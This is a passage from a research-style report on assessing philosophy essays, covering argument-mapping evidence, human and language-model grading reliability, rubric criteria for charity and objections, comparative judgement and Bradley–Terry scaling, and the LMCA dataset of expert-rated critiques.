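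van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, later pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that used the technique. Students' scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive practice. By comparison, an ordinary semester at university produced a gain of about 0.11, and critical-thinking courses in general about 0.34. In his own group's studies at the University of Melbourne, scores on the CCTST rose by around 20%. The students had a reason to try, since their better result on the two tests counted for 5% of their grade.

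These are large gains, but van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomized trial. His group also developed mapping software, and he supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis, so the two analyses are not independent. The lack of control groups probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 0.7. In a larger collection of critical-thinking studies, summarized in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), the average gain was 0.39 in studies without a control group and 0.30 in true experiments, a difference of only 0.09.

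Other explanations are possible. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, point out that students often map arguments in groups, and that people reason better in groups anyway. They also describe a study in which mapping seemed to help students who started with weak critical-thinking skills, while those who started with strong skills got worse. They suggest mapping may hold good students back. But regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, because students with unusually high or low first scores tend to score closer to average the second time.

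The most relevant study they review, by Simon Cullen and colleagues in 2018, looked at philosophy papers as well as test scores. It compared students in a philosophy course based on argument mapping with students who wanted to take it but couldn't enroll. The mapping students improved substantially more on logical reasoning puzzles, and independent judges rated their final papers higher for clarity, structure and understanding of the arguments. This is good evidence that a course can improve both puzzle scores and papers. But puzzle scores could replace ratings of the papers only if the students who did best on the puzzles also wrote the best papers, which these results don't show.

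The largest study of philosophy students uses admission tests instead. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) analyzed records of 649,511 US undergraduates, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students with high SAT Verbal scores were more likely to choose philosophy, which explains part of the major's good reputation. After adjusting for SAT scores, philosophy majors still averaged 573 on the verbal section of the GRE, the graduate school admission test, compared with 540 for other students. They averaged 157 on the LSAT, a law school admission test that consists mostly of logic, compared with 155 for other students. Philosophy ranked first among 57 majors on both.

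The adjustment isn't perfect, because the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy majors may have been better at logic from the start. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest giving students the same test, perhaps the CCTST, at the beginning and end of college. If their conclusion is right, the complaint that critical-thinking tests track verbal ability is weaker, since philosophy would partly teach that ability. But neither a high GRE score nor a high CCTST score is a reason to give a student's essay an A.

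### Scoring by machine

Written tests are expensive to score. In AACSB's *Scoring Students’ Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026), the assessment company Peregrine Global Services calls open-ended questions the most meaningful but least scalable way to assess critical thinking. Many colleges would therefore like machines to score the answers.

The CLA+ already uses a machine to score some scripts. It relies on latent semantic analysis, a technique older than modern language models that compares texts by statistical patterns in their words. On average, the machine and a human gave identical marks 64.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% for two humans. Weighted kappa was slightly lower for the machine, at 0.81 against 0.84, probably because it differed from the human by two or more points on 2.5% of marks, while two humans differed by that much on 1%. A method that cannot follow an argument can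 therefore come close to human agreement on this task, which is a reason for caution about treating such agreement as proof that the scores measure reasoning.

Language models have done well on related tasks when given context and human oversight. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o used a rubric and example answers to score school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, and its kappa with human raters was 0.73 to 0.75. When the researchers removed both the context from the prompts and the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, no better than chance. Because they changed both at once, it is unclear which mattered more, but an instructor who pastes in a rubric and an essay with no further context may get agreement closer to the lower figure.

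Training a model on human scores can also help. *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2026) compared several ways of scoring argumentative essays with a purpose-built rubric. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave the best results after training on human-scored essays, ahead of GPT-5, which was only prompted. It did particularly well on subskills whose levels were easy to tell apart. A department that wants to use a model grader should therefore probably clarify vague level descriptions first, which would also help its human graders.

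*Aligning AI and Human Judgment*, by Bao and Early, is the work closest to philosophy. Early is a philosophy professor, and the paper compares language models with trained raters on students' ethical reasoning essays, which are much more like philosophy papers than a parking letter is. Structured prompts made the models' scores more consistent, especially when the prompts told the model to check its own scoring. Still, it is easier for a model to match trained raters who apply a shared rubric than a philosophy instructor who has never written down everything that makes an essay good.

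## Writing criteria for charity and anticipated objections

Instructors' rubrics often omit how a writer should treat people who disagree. Philosophers generally admire essays that state opposing views fairly, raise serious objections to their own thesis, and concede what the other side gets right. But if graders only check whether an essay does these things, they will also reward perfunctory objections and concessions. A useful criterion has to specify how an objection or concession must contribute to the argument.

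### Good arguers and good arguments

Philosophers who study such habits call them argumentative virtues. In *Virtue Theories of Argument*, Aberdein and Cohen (2024) explain that this approach starts by asking what kind of arguer one should want to be. Their examples of virtues include fairness, open-mindedness, sincerity, and the ability to bring out the best in the people one argues with. By contrast, they would call someone with a "killer instinct" an effective arguer but not a good one, since that person might win every argument but leave nobody willing to argue with them twice.

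The obvious objection is that an argument's merit doesn't depend on its author's character. A valid proof is still valid if a bully wrote it. Aberdein and Cohen cite Jonathan Adler, who held in 2007 that an argument's strength depends entirely on how its premises relate to its conclusion. In *Virtue and argument* (2013), Bowell and Kingsbury see much to gain from identifying the virtues of good arguers, but conclude that virtue theory offers no plausible alternative definition of a good argument.

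Virtue theorists disagree about how much to concede. Aberdein and Cohen reply that Adler reduces arguments to inferences, when they are also exchanges between people. Aberdein (2023) goes further and argues that virtues are sufficient for evaluating arguments. But Cohen (2013), in *Virtue, in Context*, separates what makes an arguer praiseworthy from what makes an argument praiseworthy, and accepts that virtues cannot give a complete account.

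For grading, the critics seem right on the main point. The mark is for the essay, and one essay is weak evidence of a lasting character trait, especially if the student wrote a generous paragraph because the rubric required it. But a grader can use the virtues as a guide to where arguments go wrong. An essay that refutes a caricature of utilitarianism hasn't shown that utilitarianism is false. An essay that ignores a strong objection supports its conclusion less well than the writer thinks. An essay that doesn't concede an obvious exception reaches too broad a conclusion. Someone who agrees with Adler could mark down all three essays without thinking about the writers' characters.

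This also resolves a dilemma that Aberdein and Cohen attribute to David Godden and Geoff Goddu, and regard as serious. If theorists define the virtues by the good arguments they produce, they could drop the virtues and discuss good arguments directly. If they don't, it is unclear why those traits should produce good arguments. A grader can accept the first option, because a rubric only needs the virtues' effects on the page. Character may matter more to teachers. In a second paper, *Critical thinking and the argumentational and epistemic virtues* (2013), Bowell and Kingsbury suggest cultivating it in the hope that students will then use their skills outside the classroom.

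### What a grader can check

| Habit | Weak criterion | Stronger criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Is fair to opposing views | Gives the opposing view together with its defenders' main reason for it, and criticizes that version |
| Raising objections | Considers objections | States an objection a defender of the other side would accept as theirs, and the reply meets it |
| Conceding what is due | Acknowledges limitations | Where an objection is partly right, says which part and narrows the thesis to fit |

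Suppose two students argue that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken. The first writes:

> Some people might object that eating meat is natural. However, this objection fails. As I have shown, chickens on factory farms suffer terribly for their whole lives. Buying factory-farmed chicken is therefore wrong.

The second writes:

> The best reason to doubt my conclusion is that one purchase changes nothing. A supermarket that sells thousands of chickens will not order fewer because I bought lentils. I accept that my choice usually makes no difference. But if the shop orders chickens in batches of 1,000, about one purchase in 1,000 triggers another batch, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. If orders never responded to sales, I would have to give up this argument.

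Both paragraphs satisfy "considers objections". A hurried grader might even prefer the first, because it contains the familiar phrase "some people might object".

The first paragraph fails the stronger criterion, mainly because of its reply. Many people who eat meat do say that it is natural, so a defender of the practice might accept the objection as theirs. A philosopher who defends meat-eating probably wouldn't, so the criterion would be better if it specified a well-informed defender. The reply fails with either defender because it repeats that chickens suffer, which the objector can grant, and doesn't address whether something natural can be wrong.

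The second paragraph passes. Well-informed defenders of buying meat argue that single purchases make no difference, and the student's reply gives a reason to think they matter on average. The student also admits that most purchases change nothing and identifies a fact that would defeat the argument.

Graders could still disagree about whether the second reply "meets" the objection. A critic might say that because supermarkets throw away unsold chicken, a purchase is much less likely to trigger a new order than the student assumes. A sensible rule is that a reply meets an objection if it gives a new reason that the objector would have to answer, even if the objector has an answer. A stricter rule would make graders decide who wins the debate, and their own views about meat would then affect the mark.

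Human or model graders could also quote the objection, name the premise or step it attacks, and quote the sentence in the reply that gives a new reason. If they can't find such a sentence, the essay would get no credit for the reply. When two graders disagree, their quotations would show whether they read the essay differently or judged the same passage differently.

### What gets students to discuss the other side

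Students often leave opposing considerations out of their essays, which psychologists call myside bias. Most experiments on reducing it come from outside philosophy. In the first experiment of Wolfe and Britt (2008), *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, 86 people had to argue for or against their preferred side of a proposal. Some were told to do balanced research, and the rest could research as they liked. The instructions to do balanced research significantly increased people's use of information from the other side.

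People's notes predicted the bias in their essays, but their search patterns didn't. This suggests the writers came across opposing information but didn't think it worth writing down. People who defined a good argument as one that can be "proved by facts" were more prone to the bias. Philosophy instructors might discuss that definition early in a course, since facts alone settle few philosophical questions.

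Discussion before writing can also help. Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, found less myside bias in the essays of people who had first argued with a partner to reach a consensus. These writers were more likely to include claims that challenged their position, reconcile those claims with it, and use points their partner had raised. The researchers caution against relying too heavily on persuasive tasks to teach argument.

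These results make such criteria harder to use in grading. As with the hints on the Ennis–Weir test, a higher score may mean only that students were told to raise objections, either in the assignment or in a rubric they saw before writing. The studies also mostly measured whether students included opposing points, which can mean little, as the first chicken paragraph shows.

Students also need to respond to the objection. *Promoting Argument-Counterargument Integration in Students' Writing* (Nussbaum and Schraw, 2007) distinguishes several ways of combining arguments and counterarguments into a final position. Besides refuting the objection, a writer can weigh the two sides or change the proposal so that the objection no longer applies. *Learning to Use Benefit-Cost Arguments* (Nussbaum and Putney, 2020) follows an undergraduate who learned to do both. He used diagrams with critical questions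 about the arguments on each side, and later weighed costs and benefits on a new topic without prompting. This is encouraging, but he was only one student, and he had also studied ethical theory and taken part in many ethical discussions, so the diagrams may not explain his improvement.

A criterion that requires the reply to "meet" the objection should also allow replies that deal with the objection without refuting it. Suppose someone objects that chicken is the only cheap protein some families can get. A student could argue that the suffering matters more than the cost, or restrict the thesis to people who can easily afford something else.

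### The ideological Turing test

The stronger criterion relies on guessing what a defender of the other side would accept. The ideological Turing test replaces that guess with an experiment. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Someone writes a defense of a view they reject, and judges who hold the view read it alongside defenses by people who believe it. The writer passes if the judges can't tell the imitation from the sincere defenses. If half of the texts are imitations, judges who guess at random will be right about half the time.

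A philosophy department could use this for the part of an essay that sets out the opposing view. It would work best for positions with many living defenders. Utilitarians are easy to recruit as judges, but a student who writes about Berkeley's view that material objects exist only in minds may have trouble finding even one believer. A model grader doesn't solve this problem, because it can only predict what believers would say.

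The test also measures accuracy better than charity. Charity means interpreting a view in its most reasonable form, but many people hold their views for poor reasons. A student could pass by imitating a popular but weak argument, or fail because their defense was better than anything the sincere believers wrote. Judges might also notice differences in style unrelated to understanding. The test is good at catching caricatures, but a grader still has to decide whether the student chose a version of the view worth answering.

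### Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation

AI developers have a practical interest in measuring something similar, because people with opposing politics use the same models. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, meaning that it should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. But in its published evaluation, the company used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score the answers, rather than people from each side.

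The evaluation has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. The grader scores the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing perspectives, and refusals.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing perspectives |
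|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The figure of 35% for Sonnet 4.5 is a correction; Anthropic first published 28%.

The first two scores measure different things. To score even-handedness, the grader judges whether one of the two answers is better or both are similarly helpful. A model can therefore score very well without mentioning an objection, either by arguing forcefully for whichever side the user requests or by writing two equally thin answers.

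The score for opposing perspectives mostly measures hedging, though it seems closer to what philosophers look for. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the test, defines a score of 1 as a clear, direct and confident argument, and a score of 5 as an answer so hedged that its position is hard to discern. Only scores of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging opposing perspectives. An essay that listed caveats and never reached a conclusion would therefore count, but the second chicken paragraph might well not, because its position is clear throughout. This would be a bad way to grade philosophy essays, though it may be reasonable for a chatbot answering political questions.

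Anthropic checked the grader against other models on a smaller set of prompts. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people. But kappa for the two models was only 0.55, which implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance alone, because most pairs were even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and considers the comparison with humans more informative than kappa, but it gives no kappa for the humans.

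Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one answer stated only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 sometimes rated these pairs as even-handed, while Claude didn't. Model graders can therefore differ on whether a token acknowledgment of other views is enough.

Anthropic has kept using the evaluation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. On Anthropic's chat site, Fable 5.1 was more likely to acknowledge opposing perspectives than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic counts that as an improvement, although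 on this scale it could also mean that the model hedges more. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported slightly more even-handed answers than Opus 5 gave. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to distinguish the best models.

### False balance and the essay template

Critics could say that all such criteria encourage false balance, where a writer treats a weak position as a serious rival. The hedging score is plainly open to this charge. Models that avoid taking sides may also reinforce the status quo, as an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business notes.

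The stronger criteria are less vulnerable, because they don't require giving both sides equal weight. A student can state an objection fairly and then refute it completely. A criterion for concessions needs more care, because an essay arguing that it is wrong to torture people for fun shouldn't have to concede anything to torturers. Graders need to be able to mark that criterion "not applicable", and they should also take marks off for concessions that the other side's arguments don't justify. The same essay could still answer a real objection, perhaps from a philosopher who thinks there are no moral truths.

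The other worry is that students will all write the same essay, with a paragraph near the end beginning "Some may object" and another beginning "However". Schools already teach something similar. ASCD, an organization for educators, describes a lesson in which students practice counterarguments with a sentence frame. Many US writing classes use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, and according to *The Ubiquity Of The Toulmin Model In U.S. Education* (2014), much of the teaching consists of helping students include its elements, such as a claim, data and conditions of rebuttal. This helps beginners who would otherwise forget to consider objections, but it becomes a problem when graders reward essays just for including the parts. A grader looking for a counterargument paragraph wouldn't find one in Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, although the book consists largely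 of characters objecting to one another.

The stronger criterion can apply to an objection anywhere in an essay, but students could still learn to satisfy it with little effort. Defenders of an opposing view would usually accept several objections as their own, and a student can pick the one that is easiest to answer. To catch this, graders could write down the most serious objection they can think of before reading the student's, and then ask whether the student's is about as serious. This takes time and depends on how well the grader knows the subject, and a student who finds a better objection than the grader's shouldn't lose marks for it. But without some such check, the criterion would still reward token objections, though better disguised ones, and the problem would be worse if a developer used the criterion to train a model.

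## Choosing between an overall mark, separate criteria and paired comparison

An instructor with good criteria can read an essay with them in mind and give it one mark, score each criterion and add up the scores, or only decide which of two essays is better. The choice affects how long grading takes and what students learn from their marks, and it can change which essay gets the higher grade.

### How each format works

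In holistic scoring, the grader compares the whole essay with a written or remembered standard for each grade. This is quick, and the grader can reward merits that no criterion lists, such as showing that both sides of a debate about free will share a false assumption. But a student who gets a mark of 62 can't tell whether the argument or the prose was the problem.

Analytic scoring gives students that information, and two graders who disagree can find the criterion that divides them, but it is slower. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes how examiners in England mark English essays by 16-year-olds. For each objective, such as technical accuracy, the examiner picks a level and then a mark within that level. This takes so long that usually only one examiner marks each essay. Walland and Benton tried a shorter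 version in which examiners pick only the level, hoping to save enough time for more examiners to mark each essay. They also cite research in which several holistic markers were more reliable than one analytic marker, so a department might do better with two quick holistic marks than one analytic mark.

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and picks the better one. Several judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. Nobody has to decide whether an essay deserves 62 or 65, and a harsh judge can't lower everyone's marks. Advocates also think people compare things more reliably than they rate them one at a time. The main drawback is that judges don't explain their decisions. Walland and Benton told their judges that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and didn't ask for reasons. The lack of reasons would be awkward if a student appealed.

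Other formats fall in between. In rank ordering, judges sort a pack of essays from best to worst. In benchmark rating, raters compare each text with a few pre-selected essays that represent different levels of quality. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) compares benchmark rating with paired judgement.

### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if graders judge each criterion independently. Often one impression influences the scores for every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. A grader who gives an essay 8 for clarity because they enjoyed its elegant opening is more inclined to give it 8 for argument. The separate scores then give the student little more information than a single mark would.

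The halo effect is hard to detect from the scores alone, because students who write clearly often argue well too. The closely related marks on the CLA+ written task could reflect either the halo effect or a real link between the skills. A better test is to give graders two versions of an essay that differ only in their prose and see whether the argument score changes. Graders can also score the whole class on argument before they score anyone on clarity, though they would have to read every essay twice.

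Another problem, which Sadler noted, is that graders may change the separate scores to reach the mark they wanted. In mathematics, Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, consider a clash between the scheme's total and the grader's overall impression one of the main sources of disagreement. In their system, graders tick preset feedback items, and the blind version hides the resulting grade from them. A philosophy department could similarly hide the total until the grader has finished.

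It would be wise to ask for an overall mark as well as separate scores, since a grader's overall impression might be right even when the total of the scores is wrong. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, collected both. They let some of 211 undergraduates use AI while learning about a technical topic and writing an essay on it. A week later, all the students wrote another essay without AI. Graders gave each essay an overall rating and five separate scores. The students who had access to AI the week before, whether or not they used it, scored 0.24 standard deviations higher overall, with the largest gains in the use of evidence and in style and clarity. The overall rating alone couldn't have shown where they improved. But their average was higher on all five scores, which a halo effect would also produce.

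### What happens when graders use different formats on the same texts

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether separate scores make graders agree more, and none of those below used philosophy essays. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading four 12-year-olds' English from four texts by each pupil. In the analytic group, 13 teachers graded each text as it arrived during the semester and then gave each pupil a final grade. In the holistic group, 11 teachers read all the texts at once and gave only a final grade. Pairs of teachers gave the same final grade 66% of the time in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% in the holistic group (kappa 0.41). Teachers in both groups agreed almost perfectly on the order of the pupils, so they differed mainly in how strict they were.

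In this study, "analytic" meant grading each text separately, not scoring clarity and argument separately, so the result applies more to setting a course grade from four papers than to grading one paper. The analytic teachers may have agreed more because they roughly averaged four grades they had already given.

A larger experiment with 74 teachers gives some support to that suspicion. *Analytic or holistic* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021) again found that teachers agreed more when grading analytically, although the difference was statistically significant only in English, not in mathematics. When justifying their grades, teachers in the holistic groups referred to criteria more often, while those in the analytic groups much more often mentioned grade levels without naming any criterion. Agreement may therefore have improved partly because teachers in the analytic groups thought less about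 the criteria at the end of grading.

Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, compared the formats for marking individual essays and got the opposite result. Four teachers in Tunisia scored 24 English essays with a holistic scale and then with a multi-trait scale, and they agreed more when they used the holistic one. A sample of four teachers is too small to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that splitting a mark into parts will make it more reliable.

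Jönsson and Balan report that a 2007 review of scoring rubrics by Jonsson and Svingby found that most assessments fell short of acceptable reliability. A later review by Brookhart and Chen, they report, was more hopeful, provided that the criteria are clear and focused and the raters have enough training. A 2020 guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO) adapts a rule from Jonsson and Svingby that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for decisions about individual students, while holistic ones are easier and cheaper when only the results of a large group matter. By that rule, most philosophy instructors should use separate criteria.

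Panadero and Jonsson (2020) point out in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience, so some objections to rubrics are weaker than they sound. But Sadler's objection, that no list can include every quality that might matter, doesn't depend on anecdotes. It counts most against analytic scoring, where an unlisted merit earns no marks.

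### Whether paired comparison is worth the time

Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* compared two ways of scoring 150 English exam essays of about 500 words each. Seventeen examiners marked every essay, and other experienced examiners compared the essays in pairs. Scores from the paired comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments better than a single examiner's marks did.

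They then tested whether comparing essays explained the advantage of paired comparison over single marking. For each pair that a judge had compared, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These simulated comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones, so seeing two essays side by side apparently did not improve anyone's judgment. The benefit came from combining many people's judgments and statistically removing differences in strictness. Rescaling each examiner's marks to the same average and spread removed almost half of the advantage.

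That matters for an instructor who grades alone and has no other judges' decisions to combine. Comparative judgement also took much longer than marking in this study. A comparison took 3.5 minutes and an ordinary mark about 7, but each essay needed about 13 comparisons. At those rates, a class of 40 would take nearly 16 hours to compare and less than five to mark. Most philosophy essays are longer than 500 words, so they would probably take longer. Comparative judgement took about as long as marking every essay three times, but predicted the other results only about as well as marking them twice.

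Other studies suggest that paired comparison need not take so much time. In *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned judges to score 35 texts with a rubric or compare them in pairs. Both methods took a similar time to reach a stable ranking, not counting the time needed to write the rubric. *Marking reliability studies 2017* (2017), published by the British government, found that full paired comparison took much longer than marking, but that examiners could probably make fewer comparisons without losing predictive value. Rank ordering took about as long as marking.

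Readers should be wary of the very high reliabilities that some comparative-judgement studies report. Benton and Gallacher also had data from an adaptive version, in which the software chooses each new pair based on earlier judgements. Its reliability was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs, but its scores predicted the students' other results less well. They conclude that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability coefficient.

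### How weights can reverse a ranking

Jönsson and Balan noticed that their teachers largely agreed on which criteria mattered and how well each pupil met them, but still gave different grades. They suggest that the teachers may have given the criteria different weights. Two philosophy essays, scored out of 10 on four criteria, show how much this can matter:

| | Clarity | Structure | Argument | Originality | Total, equal weights | Total, clarity and structure doubled |
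|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 45 |
| Essay B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 41 |

Essay A is a tidy summary of familiar points, and essay B is a rougher paper with a new idea. With equal weights, B scores two points higher. If clarity and structure count double, A scores four points higher. A modest change in the rubric is enough to reverse the ranking, since A overtakes B once clarity and structure each count for more than one and a third times as much as the other criteria.

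A department can change how much a criterion counts without noticing. If it splits clarity into "grammar" and "style" and gives each a full 10 points, clarity counts double. If every essay in a class gets 8 for clarity, that criterion has no effect on the ranking, even if it is officially worth half the mark.

The other formats have the same problem. A holistic grader who prefers A is also weighing polish against originality, but nobody can see the weights. In comparative judgement, some judges would choose A and others B, and the two essays might end up close together on the scale although they have little in common. One way to choose weights is to show colleagues several pairs like this one, ask which essay in each pair deserves the higher grade, and find weights that reproduce most of their answers.

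*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined how the parts of a real rubric combine into a total score. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six by school students and 24 by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44.

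Spelling and similar conventions, together with a suitably formal register, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The models' essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings for spelling and in 70 of 72 for register. The models also did better on organization. The students had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied with one model for creative expression. The readers agreed poorly on those three criteria, so the students' lead there is less certain.

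The weight the rubric gives to form explains at most part of the models' lead over the students. The rubric gives half its points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework that the readers drew on. But the models would still lead by about 10 points without spelling and register. The four criteria on which the students averaged higher would need more than four and a half times their current weight to make the totals equal. In essays A and B, by contrast, a small change reverses the result.

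It is also weak evidence about how students and models compare in general. The gap between them was 24.75 points at the elementary level and 8.63 in high school, with only two student essays at each level. The readers had helped design the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each essay as they scored it. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old. But its breakdown of the gap into points by criterion is worth copying in any study that reports one group of essays beat another.

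### The same choice for model graders

Reading time matters much less for a model, so formats that are too slow for people become practical. The halo effect remains a risk. If a model scores four criteria in one response, its earlier scores become part of the input for the later ones, and a high mark for clarity may raise the mark for argument. Scoring each criterion in a separate call avoids this, but the model still reads the whole essay each time, so fluent prose can still affect its score for argument. Developers can also include a few calibration essays with agreed marks, much as in benchmark rating. These may correct the general level of the marks without improving the ranking, as happened with the physics essays.

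Another option is to replace scores with yes/no questions. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task and weighted each criterion from −10 to 10. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion should cover one thing, and most readers should agree on whether an answer meets it.

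To choose a model grader, the researchers had two experts and several models check answers to 101 of the tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, averaged 0.603 and 0.605 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535. On such criteria, a good model can agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. This doesn't show that the criteria capture everything that makes an answer good. A kappa of about 0.6 is only moderate for questions that the writers tried to make objective, and graders would probably agree less on whether a philosopher's reply meets an objection.

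Here is what such a list might look like for essays that assess Pryor's abortion argument:

- +8: points out that "person" can mean two different things
- +6: explains which premise becomes doubtful on each meaning
- −5: rejects the argument only because its conclusion is false

A model could check all three fairly easily. But in a 1971 paper, Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, and argued that abortion can still be permissible. A student who thought of that reply independently would get no points from this list. The instructor could add a criterion for it, but only after thinking of it. A safer design would also ask for an overall mark and send the essay to a human reader if that mark differs widely from the score on the criteria. If students choose their own topics, the instructor would also have to write a new list for almost every essay.

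Models can also compare essays in pairs. The usual way to turn the results into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a positive strength, γ. The probability that text i beats text j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the observed wins and losses, so judges don't need to compare every pair. Suppose essay X beats Y in three of four comparisons, and Y beats Z in three of four. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly, and they imply that X would beat Z 90% of the time, even though nobody compared the two.

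In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used this method with 12 open-weight models. Each model repeated 13,952 human comparisons of arguments on 20 debate topics, choosing the argument with better logic, rhetoric or contribution to resolving the disagreement. The researchers allowed ties and counted each one as a win for both arguments. The best model, Llama-70B, had a kappa of 0.493 with the human choices. Its Bradley–Terry scores had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.48 with the human ones, depending on the coefficient.

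These results are modest, but it is hard to know how much better a model could have done. The human choices came from crowdworkers rather than experts, and only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. The models were stable, changing their answers across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but repeated runs don't remove a model's biases. Some models agreed only weakly with Llama-70B but matched the human choices about as well, so a panel of different models might do better than any one of them. Showing the panel each pair in both orders would help, since some models favor the text in a particular position.

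Even a perfect set of comparisons would not produce grades. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular strength corresponds to a pass or a first, and a class of weak essays could produce the same strengths as a class of excellent ones. An instructor who wants marks has to include some essays with agreed marks in the comparisons and use them to work out marks for the rest.

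## Collecting expert ratings of philosophical arguments

The best direct evidence on how well language models judge philosophical arguments comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques. The experts agreed with each other more closely than the best model of 2025 agreed with them, though newer models have probably narrowed the gap. LMCA provides better evidence than agreement with crowdworkers because its raters knew the subjects and several of them rated some of the same texts. But it contains critiques rather than student essays, and one person gave most of the ratings.

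### Rating critiques in context

Each entry in LMCA has a position text, a critique of it, and ratings of the critique by at least one expert. The team took 168 of the original positions from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

The project rests on the premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, especially in context. Cooper and colleagues add that separate questions about an argument are sometimes easier to answer than one about its overall quality. For example, Bob's objection to utilitarianism about infinite well-being is hard to answer, but it doesn't challenge the theory's central claim. An objection based on the trolley problem does challenge that claim, since many people think more than the consequences matters there, but it relies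 on intuition. Two readers who disagree about which objection is better could still agree on all of this.

The researchers found that many of their own disagreements arose where a text gave too little context, and they treat this as evidence for the premise. This evidence is fairly weak. A better test would be to have experts rate the same critiques with and without the missing context, and check whether they agree more when they have it.

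LMCA has grown since the paper, whose text dates from September 2025. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger version.

| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques rated by Emery Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |

An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings would take more than 350 hours, not counting discussion.

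### The seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to an argument |
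| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The first two have fairly exact definitions. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. If a critique attacks only X, and X turns out to be false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3. Strength measures how much the critique should reduce confidence in the claims it attacks. A critique with a strength of 0.5 should halve the confidence of someone who had found those claims convincing.

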